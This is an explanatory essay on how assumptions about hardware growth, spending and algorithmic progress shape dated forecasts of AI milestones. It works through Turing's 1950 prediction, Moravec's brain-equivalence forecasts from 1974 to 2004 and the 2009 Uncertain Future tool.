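# How assumed hardware growth and time periods change forecasts of AI milestones

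## What a dated AI forecast has to assume

AI forecasters estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a milestone, meaning a stated level of ability such as holding a conversation that people cannot tell from a human one, or doing all of a programmer's work. Many forecasts start from computing power, partly because engineers have measured its growth for decades and partly because AI systems have tended to improve as developers gave them more of it. The forecaster estimates how much computing power the milestone needs, compares that with how much is available now, and works out how long growth will take to close the gap. Two forecasters who agree on how much is needed can still give dates more than fifteen years apart if one expects chips to improve by 40 per cent a year and the other by 20.

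### Turing's prediction and its parts

One of the earliest dated forecasts is also more complete than many later ones. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine and has to say which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with about 10⁹ bits of storage to play this game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

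The milestone in Turing's forecast is playing the imitation game. The five minutes and the 70 per cent supply a resolution rule, a test set in advance that decides whether the milestone has arrived. The storage figure is a compute requirement. The forecast period runs from 1950 to about 2000. A forecast period is different from a task time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports this measure for the testing organisation METR. Turing did not give a probability for his forecast. The 70 per cent is part of the test, and he wrote only "I believe" about his own confidence.

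Turing's forecast also implied a rate of hardware growth. The computer then running at Manchester stored about 165,000 binary digits, and he thought 10⁷ practicable with the techniques of the day. Getting from 10⁷ to 10⁹ in fifty years takes growth of less than 10 per cent a year, a doubling every seven and a half years. He thought the machines were probably fast enough already, since their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The remaining problem was programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he reckoned that sixty people working at his pace for the whole fifty years, enough to produce roughly 10⁹ digits, might finish the job if they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested building a simple "child" machine and teaching it.

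The storage requirement was itself a guess. Estimates of the brain's capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and Turing inclined to the low end. He supposed that most of this capacity was used to store visual impressions, and said he would be surprised if more than 10⁹ digits were required.

The date when computers reached 10⁹ bits of storage (125 megabytes) depends on what counts as storage. Turing included the Manchester machine's magnetic tracks, so disks ought to count, and large mainframe installations had that much disk space by about 1970. Counting only fast working memory in an ordinary home computer moves the date to about 2000. If the date for a specific number of bits can vary by thirty years, dates for vaguer milestones may vary even more.

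The test took longer to pass. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 five-minute games in Turing's three-party form, with undergraduates and with paid online participants. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted young person who knows internet slang, interrogators picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time, so they were right in 27 per cent of games, far below Turing's ceiling of 70. Without the persona, interrogators were right 64 per cent of the time. That still meets Turing's rule overall, but the figure was about 58 per cent for the online participants and 72 per cent for the undergraduates. Turing's threshold is rather low. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, came within three points of meeting it among the online participants. Jones and Bergen held the models to a harder standard, that interrogators should do no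 better than chance.

A year earlier, Jones and Bergen (2024) had used a simpler format in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, with each interrogator talking to a single party. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time and judged actual humans to be human 67 per cent of the time. The milestone can be dated to 2024 if one accepts that format, but under Turing's own format it dates to 2025, a quarter of a century later than he forecast.

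So the storage was available up to thirty years before Turing's date, but the conversation came twenty-five years after it. Hardware may still have been the obstacle. Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, which also passed when it had the persona, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 binary digits each, they fill about 6.5 × 10¹² digits, some 6,500 times what Turing allowed. The result does not show whether he set the requirement too low, or was right about what a small machine could do and wrong about how soon anybody would find the program for it.

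### From a gap to a date

Turing gave no derivation for his fifty years. A forecaster who works from hardware can supply one. If a quantity grows by the same factor every year, then after *t* years it stands at that factor to the power *t*, times its present level. Setting this equal to the requirement and solving for *t* gives:

years to the milestone = ln(requirement ÷ present level) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

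Here ln is the natural logarithm. Setting the ratio to 2 gives the doubling time. A 1,000-fold gap is very nearly ten doublings, so closing it takes about ten times the doubling time.

For current AI, the quantity is usually effective compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year. If new methods achieve with 10²⁴ FLOP what took 10²⁵ in the base year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP today counts as 10²⁶. A developer can raise effective compute by spending more money, by getting more operations for each dollar (price-performance), or by getting more ability out of each operation. The yearly growth factor of effective compute is the product of the growth factors of these three.

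The table shows this calculation for a 1,000-fold gap, using illustrative rates. Each year, spending grows 2.9-fold, algorithms improve threefold, and price-performance grows either 1.4-fold or 1.2-fold.

| What grows | Years if price-performance grows 1.4x a year | Years if it grows 1.2x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance alone | 20.5 | 37.9 |
| Price-performance and algorithms | 4.8 | 5.4 |
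| Price-performance, algorithms and spending | 2.8 | 2.9 |

The same disagreement about chips shifts the forecast by seventeen years in the top row but by about two months in the bottom row. This is because, when logarithms turn the product of the growth rates into a sum, chips at 1.4x a year contribute only 0.34 of the 2.50 total, or about 13 per cent. Arguments about Moore's law (the long-run tendency of chips to hold ever more transistors) as a guide to AI dates implicitly concern the top row.

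Raising the compute requirement tenfold also delays the forecast, by 6.8 years when only chips improve and by 11 months when everything grows. The brain estimates available to Turing spanned a factor of 100,000. The same uncertainty about a compute requirement today would spread the forecast date over 34 years in the first case and under five in the second.

The bottom row assumes that spending grows 2.9-fold a year, which multiplies a budget by about 42,000 in a decade. No company or government can keep that up for long. A 1,000-fold gap may close before spending has to level off, but a million-fold gap might not, and then the forecaster has to name the year in which it does. From that year the middle row applies, and the forecast again depends on how fast chips improve.

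### How fast the factors have been growing

The research institute Epoch AI publishes the most regular measurements of these rates. To measure price-performance, it divided the total computing performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, this ratio grew by 49 per cent a year (90 per cent confidence interval 36 to 66 per cent), doubling every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3). If only chips improved, closing a 1,000-fold gap would take 14 to 23 years at the rates in that interval.

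The average combines two very different periods. Price-performance rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have expected a 1,000-fold gain to take about 119 years, compared with ten years under the later trend. The measure also has two weaknesses. It uses peak performance from specification sheets, and it values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to have them made, which makes them look cheaper relative to Nvidia's. In mid-2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) still gave 1.3x a year as Epoch AI's estimate for hardware in general.

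Training compute has grown much faster than that, because developers have also been spending more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (version of 5 November 2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, and the cost of training 3.5x. These figures are roughly consistent, since 3.5 times 1.49 is 5.2. An older Epoch AI analysis, with data to May 2024, shows that the estimate depends heavily on which models are included. It found growth of 5.3x a year (4.9 to 5.7) for the ten largest models at any time since 2010, but 4.2x (3.6 to 4.9) after a slowdown around 2018. Adding two game-playing systems that had used unusual amounts of computing lowered the recent rate to 3.3x.

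Epoch AI has to estimate the compute used in most of these training runs from outside, and its estimates may be wrong. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, trained most of its 2026 models with under 10²⁶ FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high. If estimates were too high by the same factor every year, the growth rate would not change. If the error has been growing, training compute grew more slowly than 5x a year and algorithms accounted for more of the progress. The total rate of progress would be the same, but a slowdown in chips would delay AI milestones less than the usual figures imply. Kaplan does credit algorithms with most of the recent gain in ability.

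Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest of the three to estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. It then examines three families of Meta's LLaMA models to measure how ability rises with training compute when the algorithms don't change, since models within a family share a training recipe but differ in size. On average, ability rose by 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among leading models, ability also rose by 0.297 points a year that extra compute could not explain. On this estimate, the training compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

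The range around that 6 runs from 1 to 50, and most of that uncertainty comes from the slope, *k*. The two older LLaMA families had slopes of 0.18 and 0.20, which gave yearly gains of 5x and 4x. LLaMA 3.1 had a slope of 0.12, which gave 20x. When the slope is lower, extra compute adds less ability, so more of the observed progress must be attributed to algorithms. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they followed the models with the most efficient algorithms instead of the most capable models, they got 9x, with a range of 3 to 40.

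Other estimates are lower and closer together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, gives three: an Epoch AI figure in which the compute requirement halves every eight months (2.8x a year), a guess of about 4x by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about 3x from Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. The last estimate is for the cost of running models, not training them. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5x to 10x a year. They reached 3x by looking only at openly available models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and dividing out the falling price of hardware.

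*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), multiplies annual growth of 1.5x for hardware, 2.5x for investment and 3x for algorithms to get 11.25x, then rounds down to 10x. At that rate, closing a 1,000-fold gap takes three years. Epoch AI's latest figures, combined with Ho and colleagues' central estimate for algorithms, give 31x a year (1.49 × 3.5 × 6), which closes the gap in two years. The two-year result is much more sensitive to algorithmic progress than to hardware price-performance. Varying price-performance across its whole confidence interval shifts the result by about six weeks, while raising algorithmic progress from 1x to 50x a year shortens it from 4.2 years to 1.2.

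All of this assumes a constant growth factor, which recent data give some reason to doubt. Ho and colleagues found that the ability of leading models rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a newly trained model predicts text it has not seen, shows a sharper break. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to figures OpenAI released for 13 of its models and found that the decline after February 2026 was about seven times steeper than in the years before. Loss on one company's code is not the same as effective compute, and the steeper line could reflect bigger training runs, better data or better algorithms. Still, a forecaster who fitted a single growth rate in 2025 would want to refit it with the newer data.

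The factors are not independent either. Many algorithmic improvements pay off only in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves a factor of 1.1 in compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. Where improvements depend on scale in this way, part of what looks like algorithmic progress would vanish if training runs stopped growing. Multiplying separate factors therefore works tolerably while they all grow together, but it is least reliable for predicting what happens when one of them stops.

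### Forecasts with a condition attached

A forecaster can deal with an uncertain growth rate by making the forecast conditional on it. A conditional forecast gives P(arrival by year *t* | C), the probability that the milestone arrives by year *t* given condition C. C might be "price-performance grows by no more than 20 per cent a year until 2035". If C turns out to be false, the forecast is void and nobody scores it.

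Giving a probability for each rate of hardware growth separates disagreements that a single overall probability combines. Suppose two forecasters both give a milestone an 80 per cent chance by 2035 if chips keep improving at the old rate, and a 30 per cent chance if progress slows. One puts the chance of a slowdown at 20 per cent and the other at 80 per cent, so their overall probabilities are 70 per cent and 40 per cent. They disagree only about how likely a slowdown is, but a reader who saw just the overall probabilities would think they disagreed about AI.

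The hardware condition, like the milestone, needs a rule for deciding whether it was met. The rule must specify which chips count, whose prices to use and which years to cover. By Epoch AI's measure, "growth of no more than 20 per cent a year" held from early 2023 to mid-2024 but not over the period to the end of 2025.

The probability should also differ depending on whether we learn that chip progress has slowed or somebody slows it. Statisticians write the probability in the second case as P(arrival by year *t* | do(C)), in a notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced. A slowdown that forecasters merely observe is evidence about its causes. Engineers may have hit a physical limit, or investors may have lost interest in AI and chipmakers cut their research. If investors lost interest, spending will be weak too. In the bottom row of the table, with chips at 1.2x, reducing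 spending growth from 2.9x to 1.5x lengthens the wait from 2.9 years to 4.1. Most of the delay comes from the weak spending that the chip slowdown led forecasters to expect.

A slowdown in hardware growth that a government imposes, say by taxing new chip factories, isn't evidence about investors' willingness to fund AI, but it still has consequences, which may include slower algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* offers three explanations of where algorithmic progress comes from. Researchers may simply have better ideas, faster hardware may make practical some methods that were useless on slower machines, or finding good algorithms may take many experiments, each of which uses computing power. If either of the last two is right, hardware drives much of the progress that forecasters attribute to algorithms. The framework's evidence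 is that hardware and algorithms have contributed about equally in fields as different as chess engines and optimisation software, which better ideas alone would not explain. The framework presents this conclusion as speculative.

A rough estimate of the effect on a forecast date can assume that algorithmic progress, measured in logarithms, slows in proportion to the slowdown in training compute growth. Cutting chip growth from 1.4x to 1.2x a year then also cuts the algorithmic gain from 3x to about 2.7x a year. The wait increases from 2.8 years to 3.1, or by about four months, twice the delay in the table. The delay could be longer or shorter, depending on how much experimentation needs new chips.

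## Moravec's forecasts from the falling cost of computing, 1974 to 2004

Trying to make a robot see in the 1970s convinced Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford University and later at Carnegie Mellon, that computers were too slow to imitate a person. Turing had thought the machines of 1950 were probably fast enough. Moravec (1998) recalled in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* that each camera image had about a million points. The laboratory's computer took seconds to go through every point once and hours to match the views from two eyes, while human vision does far more every tenth of a second. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought existing computers were good enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought it needed better hardware, and he tried to work out how much hardware would match a brain and when people could afford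 it.

Moravec forecast when a machine would match the general performance of the human brain, a milestone he called human equivalence. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) looked back over thirty years of his own estimates. The table combines that account with what he wrote when he made them.

| Written | Brain's operations per second | Assumed fall in the cost of computing | Machine | Date |
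|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 to 1978 | 10¹² | 100-fold a decade, then faster | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About ten years later |
| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | Not stated | A supercomputer | About 2000 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | 1,000-fold every twenty years | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Halving every year, after slower falls earlier | A $1,000 computer | By about 2030 |

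### A cheaper machine and a later date

Moravec first estimated the brain's computing power by comparing its switching operations with those in computer circuits. The computers available to AI researchers performed about a million operations a second, a millionth of his estimate for the brain. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he proposed closing the gap with a million small computers, each somewhat weaker than his laboratory's PDP-10. At about $1,000 each, they would cost a billion dollars. He expected the same computing power to cost a million dollars ten years later.

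The lower price of a million dollars required computing costs to fall 1,000-fold in a decade. In the past they had fallen tenfold every five years, or 100-fold in a decade. Moravec expected a 100-fold drop in the first five years because manufacturers were starting to put microprocessors into washing machines and televisions. At the old rate, the machine would have reached that price five years later.

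Nobody funded a project on that scale. By the end of the 1970s Moravec hoped for a single supercomputer in about twenty years if people put as much effort into AI as into the weapons laboratories, and by the mid-1980s he thought even that unlikely. *Mind Children* (1988) moved the milestone to a personal computer and raised the estimate to 10¹³ operations a second. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec based the forecast on a trend in which machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), McCarthy, who refereed the manuscript, called the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate" and asked Moravec to be franker about his wishful thinking.

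Between 1978 and 1998, Moravec's estimate of the computing needed to match the brain rose 100-fold, which takes 6.6 doublings of computing per dollar to make up. The amount he expected anyone to spend on one machine fell from a billion dollars to a thousand, which takes another twenty doublings. The lower spending assumption therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the extra wait, and the higher estimate for the rest.

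### From the retina to the brain

The 1998 estimate has the fullest derivation. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand what it computes and roboticists had written programs that do much the same. The optic nerve carries about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. In MIPS (millions of instructions per second), the calculation goes:

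- Retina: 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10⁹ instructions a second = 1,000 MIPS
- Brain: 1,000 MIPS × 100,000, the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second

Ten years earlier, Moravec had used the same figure for the retina but scaled it up by the number of neurons, a factor of about 10,000. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This raised the requirement tenfold and delayed the forecast date by 3.3 doubling times. The volume-based estimate assumes efficient programs that reproduce the combined function of groups of about a thousand neurons. It allows only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which Moravec thought too few to simulate one.

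Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to do that, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and concluded that the match supported his estimate. But he had no independent measure of that fraction. A brain estimate ten times higher would have fitted the result just as well if Kasparov had applied a three-hundredth of his brainpower.

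The journal also published *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), an exchange between Moravec and several readers. One reader, Anders Sandberg, doubted that the retina was typical, because it is flat and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do much more computing. Sandberg also compared neuron counts. The brain has 10¹¹ to 10¹² neurons and the retina 10⁸, a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten or a hundred times too small, but a smaller ratio than Moravec's gives a smaller brain estimate, so on Sandberg's numbers the figure was ten to a hundred times too large.

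His other calculation gave 10¹⁶ instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's estimate. He assumed 10⁸ cortical columns (clusters of about 100 neurons), each linked to 1 per cent of the others, with 100 signals a second crossing each link and one instruction per signal.

Moravec replied that volume was a better guide than neuron count, because the same material can as easily evolve into two small neurons as one large one. He did not think counting signals measured useful computation. He conceded that the retina might mislead in either direction. It may have evolved to hold more computing than average tissue, because vision matters so much and the retina has to be thin, or less, because it has to be transparent. Sandberg's figures run from 10¹² to 10¹⁶ operations a second, with Moravec's in the middle. Computers would take 13 years to cross that range if their power doubled every year,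 and 27 if it doubled every two years.

### Why he waited for the $1,000 computer

The fastest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors a decade later to be more than powerful enough to match a brain. He did not forecast the milestone for 2008, however, because he did not expect anybody to use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars for work any person could do while physicists and weapons designers needed it for problems that nothing else could solve. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans, and he put that price at about $1,000 for the "brain".

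From 1960 to 1990 computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) attributes this to AI researchers' use of cheaper and cheaper machines: $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. As the price of computing fell, more people got machines, but each program got no more power. Around 1990 researchers reached the bottom of the price range, and from then on the power available to each program doubled every year. A forecaster who extended the price trend in 1960 would have been right about computers but would have predicted AI progress thirty years too early.

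### Whose computer sets the pace?

This history led the economist Robin Hanson to ask whose computing power mattered. If it was the typical researcher's, funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it was the best-equipped researcher's, Moravec had to show that nobody in AI had used much more than 1 MIPS before 1990. But Hanson thought some had used the Connection Machine, a parallel computer with thousands of small processors.

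Moravec tried running his robot program on a parallel computer in 1992, but the processors spent so long communicating that the program never got more than about 40 MIPS, only twice what his desktop workstation gave him. Giving all of AI's computers to 1 per cent of its laboratories would have made each of those laboratories 100 times better equipped and put them about seven years ahead, but he guessed that the political fallout would have cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson replied that, by Moravec's logic, sharing a tenth of the money among a hundredth of the researchers would still have increased progress.

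Moravec responded with a toy model. A thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year, and each has a 100-MIPS computer that costs the same. Human-level AI needs 10⁸ MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. The gap is a millionfold, or twenty doublings, so AI arrives in year 20. If funders dismiss half the researchers and double the computing for the others, the hardware is ready in year 19. Dismissing seven-eighths of them brings it to year 17. If only ten remain, each with a $10 million machine, it is ready in year 14. (In this version nobody spends the saved salaries. Putting them into computers as well would gain at most another year.)

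Halving the price every year was the fastest rate in Moravec's history of computing. He thought computer capacity had doubled every two years from World War II until about 1980, and every 18 months in the 1980s. The table shows his model's results at all three rates, rounded up to whole years.

| Researchers | Computing power each | Doubling every year | Every 18 months | Every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
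| 1,000 | 1x | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 |
| 500 | 2x | Year 19 | Year 29 | Year 38 |
| 125 | 8x | Year 17 | Year 26 | Year 34 |
| 10 | 100x | Year 14 | Year 20 | Year 27 |

Going from his fastest rate to his slowest adds twenty years in the top row. Dismissing 99 per cent of the field brings the date forward by only six years at the fastest rate but thirteen at the slowest, because a hundredfold advantage lasts longer when everyone else catches up slowly. If year 1 is 1998, the top row gives 2017, 2027 and 2037. Moravec's published date, before 2030, fits a doubling time of 18 months better than the yearly doubling he saw at the time. In his December 2000 article *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he allowed "two or three decades" to close a millionfold gap, which covers both rates.

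The table shows the years when the hardware would be ready. AI would arrive in those years only if the remaining researchers had finished the software by then, and Moravec did not believe that ten people could make enough attempts. He wrote that discoveries depend partly on luck, and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets. Hanson asked how many attempts AI needs, what each one costs, and how the rate of success depends on both researchers and computers, none of which the model specified. He pointed out that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

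Hanson also questioned the evidence that hardware determined the pace of AI progress. Moravec had cited chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting, where programs had improved as computers did. But many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they needed so much processing power, and had chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge and faster computers might not help. Moravec thought these researchers had made a giant mistake by copying only the conscious surface of human thought, because most intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second as well as terabytes of knowledge.

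Hanson pressed Moravec on how machines would acquire knowledge. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly had 100 trillion operations a second. He also expected bigger systems to need far more experiments and data than anyone had gathered, and he hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for them. The date would then depend on how soon that industry grew as well as on the price of chips.

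### What Moravec predicted for 2010

Later writers have attributed a much earlier date to Moravec. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a general attack on using the brain to forecast when AI will arrive, opens with an imaginary Moravec announcing in 1988 that strong AI will arrive in about 2010. The blog Astral Codex Ten repeated the date two months later, saying that Moravec "predicted human-level AI by 2010", as quoted in an index entry titled *Hans Moravec*.

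The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, traced the date to one sentence in *Mind Children*, where Moravec made a conditional forecast about hardware. If computing kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach the necessary 10 trillion operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, skimmed the book and found that it predicted human-equivalent computing power on a personal computer in forty years, and machines that surpass people in every important way within fifty. Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have moved his date later by 1998, after watching ten years go by.

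Moravec predicted that a supercomputer would be as powerful as a brain in 2010, but he did not expect AI researchers to get one, and he expected humanlike performance later. The physicist Roger Penrose, reviewing *Mind Children* in The New York Review of Books in February 1990, took Moravec to mean forty years, and thought even that might be too short. In 1991 Moravec put robots with humanlike reasoning in 2030 to 2040, and "the dumb robot", with the brainpower of a reptile, in 2000 to 2010. In 1998 he wrote that *Mind Children* had scheduled humanlike performance for forty years ahead.

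The supercomputer arrived early. A footnote in the dialogue dates it to 2008 and describes Moravec's forecast as nearly right. By Moravec's account, several machines had passed 10 trillion operations a second by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech reached that speed with 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about $6 million. His forecast for robots was less accurate. In 1998 he expected small home vacuum robots by 2005 and multipurpose robots with a lizard's competence by 2010. By 2010, shops were selling the vacuum robots but not the multipurpose ones.

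Moravec caused some of the confusion himself by giving several dates for AI itself. The 1998 preface implies about 2038. In the exchange that spring, he said he was working "towards AI around 2020". A year later, he wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that robot brains running at 100 trillion instructions a second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, some twenty years after he expected computers of that speed to be cheap. In another comment on the dialogue, the essayist Gwern Branwen interpreted the hardware date as the earliest that serious research could start, since researchers need the machines first, and said Moravec did not commit himself on how long that research would take. Moravec seldom stated the delay between the hardware and AI, so a reader who confuses the two dates can be off by twenty years.

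### The computers and the AI of the 2020s

The hardware forecasts have held up well. *Review Of Mind Children By Hans Moravec* (2025) compares them with Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card from 2022 that does about 80 trillion operations a second at low precision and cost $2,000 to $4,000 in January 2025. That is 20 to 40 trillion per $1,000, more than the 10 trillion forecast in *Mind Children* for 2030. The 1998 forecast of 100 trillion was still 2.5 to 5 times higher than what $1,000 could buy. If the price-performance of such cards grew by 49 per cent a year, as Epoch AI found for data-centre chips, $1,000 would buy 100 trillion between 2027 and 2029.

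Yearly doubling did not last. In 1997 a personal computer costing a few thousand dollars offered a little over 100 MIPS, or 10⁸ instructions a second. Reaching the RTX 4090's speed from there took nearly twenty doublings in about 28 years, or one every 17 months. This comparison favours the newer chip, because Moravec measured general-purpose computing and a graphics card does well only at some kinds of calculation. He thought a general-purpose machine might need ten times the resources of a specialised one for the same task. If we divide the card's speed by ten, the 1998 forecast will probably miss its date by several years. But neural networks mostly use the card's specialised arithmetic, so the full figure seems fairer for running AI.

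Moravec estimated the computing needed to run a humanlike mind, but training one takes far more. He partly anticipated this in 1998, suggesting that factories might train robots on supercomputers 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers, then copy the results into every robot. Kaplan gave 10²⁶ FLOP as a ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Finishing a run of that size in four months takes about 10¹⁹ operations a second, which is 100,000 times Moravec's estimate for the brain and 100 times the power of his proposed factory supercomputer. AI companies now buy such machines. In 1998, when a reader proposed a $20 million crash project, Moravec replied that it would take hundreds of millions and that too few people expected AI to pay for itself. The spending also bears on Hanson's question about knowledge. Developers now give models much of their knowledge by training them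 on enormous amounts of text, so a shortage of knowledge has partly become a need for more computing.

AI has not followed Moravec's timetable for robots. He expected machines to gain abilities in the order animals evolved them, starting with a lizard's sense of space, then a mouse's ability to learn, a monkey's imagination and finally human reasoning, with each stage taking about a decade. AI systems now prove theorems, write software and pass for people in five-minute conversations, but the *Review Of Mind Children By Hans Moravec* notes that robots are much rarer than he expected. A metaphor from the 1998 paper has held up better. It compares growing computing power to a flood rising over a landscape of human skills, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. AI learned to converse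 sooner than the metaphor suggests, but robots' physical skills have lagged roughly as it implies.

Moravec's dates for full human equivalence, from about 2030 to 2050, have yet to pass. They will be harder to judge than Turing's, because Moravec estimated the computing power required but didn't specify how to decide whether a machine had matched the human mind.

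## The Uncertain Future: splitting one forecast into separate beliefs, 2009

Moravec combined an estimate of the brain's computing power, a price trend and a guess about budgets into one date. A reader who doubted the date could not easily tell which of these to question, or how confident Moravec was in any of them. In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) introduced The Uncertain Future, a web application that kept such assumptions separate. They built it at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Users entered a probability distribution for each assumption, and the program calculated what those beliefs implied about when human-level AI would arrive. The application's *Frequently Asked Questions* defined that milestone as the ability to solve problems, take initiative and achieve real-world goals as competently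 as a person. Like Moravec, the developers gave no test for deciding whether a machine had reached it.

### The case against one story or one trend

Rayhawk and colleagues argued that AI depends on so many variables that a forecaster needs to consider a great number of scenarios, rather than the single detailed one that many writers about the future describe. They cited work by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman as evidence that even experts are too confident in specific scenarios they can easily picture. A scenario with five steps, each 80 per cent likely given the steps before it, has only a 33 per cent chance of coming true. Rayhawk and colleagues wrote that many users of the tool turned out to assign only a minority of their total probability to their own "mainline" scenario.

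Rayhawk and colleagues objected to trend lines because a trend can break when the conditions behind it change. Over several decades, chips might reach physical limits, a nuclear war might interrupt research, or scientists might find ways to raise human intelligence, and these events could affect one another. Forecasters who extended trends also tended to leave out probabilities. Rayhawk and colleagues cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book predicted when AI would arrive without giving a probability for the predicted range.

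Predictions that aren't split into separate beliefs also make it hard to learn from disagreement. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 predictions and gave each a single median date. The experts' dates differed greatly from one another and looked no different from non-experts' dates. With one date per person, a reader can see that two experts are thirty years apart but not whether they disagree about hardware or about the brain.

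### From a user's beliefs to a date

The developers divided AI into two kinds. Brain-based AI would copy the human brain in software, while designed AI would follow some theory of intelligence instead. For brain-based AI, the tool's documentation in *A5 Math* gives this formula:

P(brain-based AI by year *t*) = P(AI is possible) × P(enough hardware by *t*) × P(enough knowledge of the brain by *t*)

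Hardware is sufficient once computing power per dollar, multiplied by the budget of the best-funded project, exceeds what a brain model needs. Users gave a distribution for each of these three quantities. For computing power per dollar, they did this by estimating the year in which Moore's law would level off. The program then bent the trend in computing power per dollar gradually towards a ceiling that depended on that year.

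Beside each question, users could read what experts had said and adopt one of their views. In 2005, Gordon Moore had expected his own law to last another 10 to 20 years, while Pat Gelsinger, a senior manager at Intel, had expected it to last through 2029. For the brain's computing power, the tool listed Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of 2 × 10¹⁹. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, choosing Bostrom's figure over Kurzweil's delays the necessary hardware by 21 to 26 years. If the trend levels off during those years, hardware may never reach Bostrom's figure.

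Suppose a user thinks AI is 90 per cent likely to be possible, and sees a 60 per cent chance of enough hardware by 2040 and a 30 per cent chance of enough knowledge of the brain by then. Multiplying these gives brain-based AI a 16 per cent chance by 2040. For designed AI, users entered a distribution over dates, and suppose this user's puts 25 per cent before 2040. The formula in *A6 Math* adds the two chances and subtracts their product, to avoid counting futures with both kinds twice, which gives a 37 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2040.

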